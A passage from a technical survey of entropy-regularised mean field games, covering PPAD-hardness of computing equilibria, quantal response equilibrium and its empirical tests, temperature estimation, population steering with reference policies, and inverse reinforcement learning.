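### Why no method can be fast in every game

Each guarantee for the original game assumes some structure beyond smooth rewards and transitions. These assumptions are hard to drop because the general problem is PPAD-complete, as Yardim and colleagues prove.

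PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Its defining problem concerns an enormous network of one-way links, where every point has at most one link in and one link out, and a short program returns the neighbours of any point. Given one point where a chain starts, the task is to find another point where a chain starts or ends. One must exist because a chain in a finite network has to end somewhere, but following the chain may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it efficiently. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and researchers conjecture that none exists.

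The theorem holds even for games with two time steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. The rewards in these games are built from ordinary arithmetic, maxima and minima. The proof translates a circuit of simple arithmetic and comparison operations into a game where an approximate equilibrium gives a consistent set of values for the circuit.

The accuracy in the theorem determines what it implies about temperature. The task is to find a policy with exploitability of at most ε/|S|, where |S| is the number of states and ε is some fixed positive constant. Over two periods, a regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2η log|A|. It is therefore accurate enough if

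η ≤ ε / (2|S| log|A|).

Suppose an algorithm could solve every regularised game in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/η. At the temperature above, 1/η is polynomial in the size of the game, so the algorithm would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. If the conjecture is right, no such algorithm exists. The argument also applies to approximate solvers, because we can allot half of the permitted error to the solver and half to the entropy term. The theorem covers every way of reaching a classical equilibrium, including prior descent and annealing, so these methods can be fast in many games but not in all.

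The required temperature falls as the game grows. If ε were 0.1, a game with ten actions and 1,000 states would need η to be about 0.00002. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed temperature such as 0.1, or for an exploitability that does not shrink with the number of states. Yardim and colleagues also prove hardness for rewards that are linear in the mean field, but there the desired accuracy is part of the input. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε therefore remains possible, and so perhaps does one that runs in time polynomial in 1/η.

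In stationary games, a high temperature does not remove the difficulty. Yardim and colleagues show that even when everyone follows one fixed policy, finding a population distribution that stays the same from step to step is PPAD-complete, again at an accuracy of ε/|S|. Their construction works with transitions that do not depend on the players' actions, so it still applies when each state offers only one action. Entropy is then always zero and the temperature η has no effect, so the problem is equally hard at every η.

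## When the regularised game is itself the intended model

Researchers use prior descent, annealing and the algorithms for the original game to find the classical equilibrium, and they count any distance from it as error. Others want the regularised equilibrium itself, because they think that real players randomise, or that a designer could make them do so. If they are right, accuracy depends on whether the entropy term describes the players correctly, not on closeness to the classical equilibrium.

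### Players who misjudge their rewards

In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players estimate the reward of each action with some error and pick the action with the highest estimate. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities for all players that they reproduce when they respond to it in this way.

Softmax choice follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, whose density is a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail. Let the perceived value be U(a) = Q(a) + ε(a), where the errors ε(a) are independent and P(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/η)). Let w(a) = exp(Q(a)/η), and let Z be the sum of w(a) over all actions.

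1. U(a) is at most u with probability exp(−w(a) e^(−u/η)).
2. Multiplying over the actions, the highest perceived value is at most u with probability exp(−Z e^(−u/η)). Its density is therefore (Z/η) e^(−u/η) exp(−Z e^(−u/η)).
3. For a to come top with perceived value u, U(a) must equal u and all the others must be lower. The density of this event is (w(a)/η) e^(−u/η) exp(−Z e^(−u/η)).
4. At every u, this is w(a)/Z times the density in step 2, so a comes top with probability w(a)/Z.

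In a one-shot game, the quantal response equilibrium with these errors is therefore exactly the regularised equilibrium with plain entropy. The temperature η measures the size of the errors, whose standard deviation is about 1.28η. If players also overrate each action a by η log q(a) on average, the equilibrium is regularised towards a reference policy q. Other error distributions correspond to other bonuses, a link that *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes as well known. Listing an action twice raises its probability because the errors are independent, which gives the player two chances to overrate it.

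Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that the random term could represent something the player cares about but the modeller has left out, rather than a mistake. Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, show that rational players with differing tastes can produce any distribution of actions that a quantal response equilibrium generates, without anyone having to randomise.

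Errors and tastes have different implications even when they produce the same behaviour. In the crowding game where L is better by 2 − 3p, 57% of players choose L at η = 1, and exploitability is 0.123. If the spread comes from errors, players could gain that much on average by judging better, but if it comes from tastes, those on R prefer to be there.

Tastes also tend to last. If fresh errors make 1% of the remaining players leave a system at each step, 39% have left after fifty steps, as in the earlier example. But if a fixed 1% of players dislike the system, they leave at once and everyone else stays.

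### Mistakes over several periods

In games with more than one period, the match with the regularised equilibrium depends on what players expect of their own later choices. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, compare three versions, all with softmax choices. To see the difference, take the earlier choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and going to a state in which one action pays 1 and nine others pay 0. At η = 1, the versions give:

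| What players expect of their later choices | Type of equilibrium | Value of the state | Probability of going there |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will choose the best action | Boltzmann | 1 | 62% |
| They will randomise, which has no value in itself | Quantal response | 0.23 | 43% |
| They will randomise, and the entropy counts as reward | Regularised | 2.46 | 88% |

The first row describes players who overlook their future mistakes, the second describes players who anticipate them, and the third describes people whose tastes change. If the shocks are real rewards with mean zero, the best of several actions is worth η log Z on average, which equals the value in the soft Bellman recursion. People with changing tastes like having ten options because one is likely to suit them on the day. So over several periods, the regularised equilibrium fits rational players with unobserved tastes better than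 it fits players who make errors.

Eich and colleagues show that the three versions coincide as η goes to zero or infinity, but find that they give different policies at intermediate temperatures in sequential rock-paper-scissors. They also prove that the quantal response version is a first-order approximation of the regularised one. The two recursions differ by the entropy term, which is at most η log n per step with n actions.

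*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends quantal response equilibrium to games played in stages. This version violates the invariance principle, which requires that different presentations of the same strategic choices have the same solution. Suppose A, B and C are equally good. A player who picks among all three chooses A with probability 1/3. If the player must first decide between A and "B or C", the probability of A rises to 1/2 in the quantal response version. It stays at 1/3 under the regularised objective, because the entropy of the later choice between B and C adds η log 2 to the value of "B or C".

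*Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) adds uncertainty about the population's starting distribution and allows a general class of bonuses. Players receive the bonus only for their current choice, so they anticipate the randomness of their later choices but place no value on it. In an epidemic game with four possible starting distributions, the robust policy earned an average reward of −22.17, compared with −22.00 to −22.20 for policies designed for one of the four. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras call their policy non-exploitable, but they measure exploitability as the distance from the best response under their own objective. A score of zero therefore means that the algorithm solved the new game, but does not show how much a player could gain in the original one.

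Eich and colleagues also model people who plan only a few steps ahead. Both papers test their methods on simulated games, so their results don't show how well any of these equilibria describes real populations.

### Measuring the temperature

If η describes people, a modeller has to estimate it. Suppose 60% of players choose L in the crowding game. The equilibrium condition

log( p/(1−p) ) = (2 − 3p)/η

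then gives η ≈ 0.49. A good fit here is weak evidence, because some temperature fits every share between 1/2 and 2/3. A better test is to double all the rewards. If η stays the same, the share on L should rise to about 62.5%.

Laboratory experiments also provide estimates of the temperature η. According to *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), 1/η = 1.05 best fits a set of two-player experiments by Selten and Chmura. At that temperature, a player picks an action worth one unit more than the alternative 74% of the time.

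Such fits mean little if the modeller can choose the error distribution freely. Haile and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, some error distribution will then fit any behaviour in which players use every action. This holds when the errors are independent across actions, and also when they have identical distributions but may be correlated. For example, suppose L is better than R by 1, but 90% of people choose R. The modeller can set the error on L to zero and make the error on R 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. The errors are independent and average zero, yet R looks better 90% of the time.

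They conclude that testing the theory needs further assumptions, not that the theory is wrong. Assuming independent and identically distributed errors restricts behaviour, since the better action must then be chosen more often. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* instead places four conditions directly on how players respond to payoffs, and finds strong restrictions without assuming a formula for those responses. A modeller can also vary the payoffs across several games while assuming that the error distribution stays the same.

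Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran an experiment with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the classical equilibrium, raising a player's own prize for one action does not change how often that player chooses it, because the player's probabilities must keep the opponent indifferent between actions. Players who make errors choose the action more often when its prize rises. If the prize for matching on the first action rises from 16 to 32 in their payoff table, and the other prizes stay at 16, the matching player's classical probability of choosing that action remains 50%, while the softmax probability at η = 4 rises to 67%.

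Under restrictive assumptions, the tests rejected quantal response behaviour for 70% of participants. The rate fell to 30% when Hoelzemann and colleagues let each participant have their own attitude to money and their own error distribution. But the estimates strongly reject the softmax formula. Small and extremely large errors were more common than the formula implies, and moderate ones were rarer. Participants also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen, as if a reference policy favoured it. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for noisy choice than for Shannon entropy with a uniform reference.

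If people have different values of η, a single value may not fit the population even when everyone follows the softmax formula. Suppose half of a population has η = 0.1 and half has η = 1. When one of two actions is better by 0.5, 81% choose it, as they would if everyone had η = 0.35. When it is better by 2, 94% choose it, as they would if everyone had η = 0.72. A single η estimated in a game with one of these payoff gaps would therefore mispredict choices in a game with the other.

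The modeller also cannot raise an estimated temperature for convenience. In the crowding game, the estimate of 0.49 is below 0.73, the temperature at which repeated best response starts to converge, so the modeller needs another algorithm. A coordination game with a similar temperature may still have several equilibria.

### Players who are still learning

Guo and colleagues give a different reason to randomise. Their players do not know the rewards or how the state changes, and must learn both over many rounds of play. The entropy bonus represents the information they gain by trying different actions.

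However, the bonus rewards randomness even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose L gives an average reward of 1 and R gives 0. A player with η = 1 who has learned this still chooses R 27% of the time, or about 2,700 times in 10,000 rounds. If the temperature in round t is instead 1/log t, the expected number is about nine. A real learner could not pick this schedule in advance, because how fast the temperature should fall depends on the unknown gap between the rewards.

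Guo and colleagues say that players should explore freely at first and become greedy towards the end. But in their linear-quadratic game η is constant, and when the final penalty is small, players randomise more towards the end, the opposite of what we would expect if they were learning.

A constant amount of exploration is easier to justify when a population has steady turnover. Players explore less as they gain experience, but newcomers keep arriving, so the total amount of exploration may stay the same. But the players in such a population have different temperatures, and a single softmax policy may describe the population poorly.

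### Steering a population

In *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2021), Guan, Zhou and colleagues proposed using the reference policy to influence a population's behaviour. In their model, a coordinator wants a certain group behaviour but does not know the agents' rewards. The agents know their rewards and care only about themselves. The coordinator supplies a reference policy q, and each agent incurs a relative entropy penalty for departing from it, so the temperature sets how closely the agents follow q.

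In one example, agents move around a network and receive a reward only at the end. The reward is (v − m)², where v is the value of the agent's final node (1.5 for node 3 and 1 for node 4) and m is the share of the population there. The coordinator wants both nodes occupied, so the reference policy q sends agents to each with roughly equal probability. Without the penalty, repeated best response sends everyone to one node and then to the other. With the penalty, the iteration converged. More agents ended up at node 3 when η was 1/3, while at η = 10 the reference policy largely determined where agents went.

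The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simplified version where everyone chooses once between the two nodes and q is an even split.

| Temperature | Share at node 3 | Average reward | Most an agent could gain by ignoring the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 75% | 0.563 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 0.609 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.629 | 0.337 |

The classical equilibrium already puts a quarter of the agents at node 4, so the coordinator needs entropy only to help the algorithm find the equilibrium, not to get both nodes occupied. Steering raises the average reward because agents at node 3 ignore the crowding they cause for one another. But stronger steering also increases how much each agent could gain by ignoring it.

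Guan and colleagues prove that in a population of N agents, none can gain more than order 1/√N by deviating. That gain includes the penalty, so the guarantee assumes that agents really incur it. A company that owns a fleet of robots can write the penalty into their software, though the robots are then no longer self-interested in the usual sense. Independent drivers would ignore it unless departing from the recommended route had a drawback for them, such as effort or expense.

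An authority could charge them, but it sees only which road a driver took and not the probabilities behind the choice. It could instead base the charge on the population's behaviour. In a one-shot game, suppose that everyone who chooses a pays

η log( μ(a)/q(a) ),

where μ(a) is the share choosing a. The charge becomes a subsidy when an action is less popular than the reference policy recommends. This charge makes the artificial crowding described earlier real, so the regularised mean field is a classical equilibrium of the game with charges, and nobody has to randomise. In the simplified example at η = 1/3, agents at node 3 would pay 0.098 and those at node 4 would receive 0.139. With several periods, the authority would need the share choosing each action in every state.

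### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Many explanations usually fit the same data, so the analyst needs a way to choose among them. In *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) choose the policy with the most entropy, but assume that the players are at a classical equilibrium.

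The analyst assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and tolls, with unknown weights. From the data, the analyst estimates the stationary mean field μ and the discounted total of each feature, then finds the highest-entropy policy that keeps μ unchanged from step to step and reproduces those totals. This policy earns the same total reward as the observed one, whatever the weights are. Since the observed policy was optimal against μ, the new one is too, and together with μ it forms an exact classical equilibrium. This argument requires μ to stay at its observed value. If the analyst lets μ vary, the result may not be an equilibrium.

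Suppose every driver takes road A or road B, which have identical features, and nobody takes the slower road C. An analyst who knows only the feature totals cannot tell how the drivers divide between A and B, so the method picks an even split. The entropy here reflects the analyst's ignorance, and the drivers may all take A out of habit.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) extends the approach to more flexible reward functions. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues extend it to long-run average rewards in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). In their numerical examples of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies are close to the equilibrium ones.

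Anahtarci and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Chen and co-authors, who assume that the players are at a regularised equilibrium. The choice of equilibrium can change the rewards inferred from the same data. Suppose two thirds of players choose L and one third choose R. If they are at a classical equilibrium, the two actions have equal rewards. If they follow a softmax policy with η = 1, the reward for L is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The maximum-entropy calculation can also produce 0.69, as the policy's coefficient on a feature that records whether a player chose L, when that is the only feature. An analyst who assumes a classical equilibrium should not read that coefficient as a reward.

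An analyst who assumes a classical equilibrium can infer the wrong rewards from behaviour when people make mistakes. In the game where L is always better, by 3 − 2p when a share p of players choose L, 20% of softmax players choose R at η = 1. Because players choose both actions, an analyst who rules out mistakes must conclude that the two are equally good, although L is better by 1.40. Assuming softmax choice avoids this error but leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined, because multiplying all rewards and η by the same positive number does not change behaviour.

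### What to do about the bias

If softmax choice describes the players, removing the entropy bias makes the prediction worse. In the crowding game with 60% of players on L, prior descent would move the predicted share to 67%. The modeller should instead estimate the temperature η and report how sensitive the prediction is to it. If the data were consistent with any η from 0.1 to 1, the predicted share would lie between 57% and 65%. Evidence like that of Hoelzemann and colleagues is a reason to try bonuses other than entropy too.

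When entropy represents exploration, the bias it introduces is a drawback players accept while learning the game. Once they know the game, the bias is an error, so the entropy weight η should fall as they learn.

A designer who chooses η and q intends the population to move away from the classical equilibrium, and has to defend the outcome and explain why players would accept the penalty. When an inverse method assumes classical behaviour, entropy adds no bias to the players' objective, but the method still depends on the assumption that the players were at a classical equilibrium, which needs checking.

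None of these defences applies if the modeller added entropy only to make an algorithm converge. In that case, the distance from the classical equilibrium is still an error to reduce.
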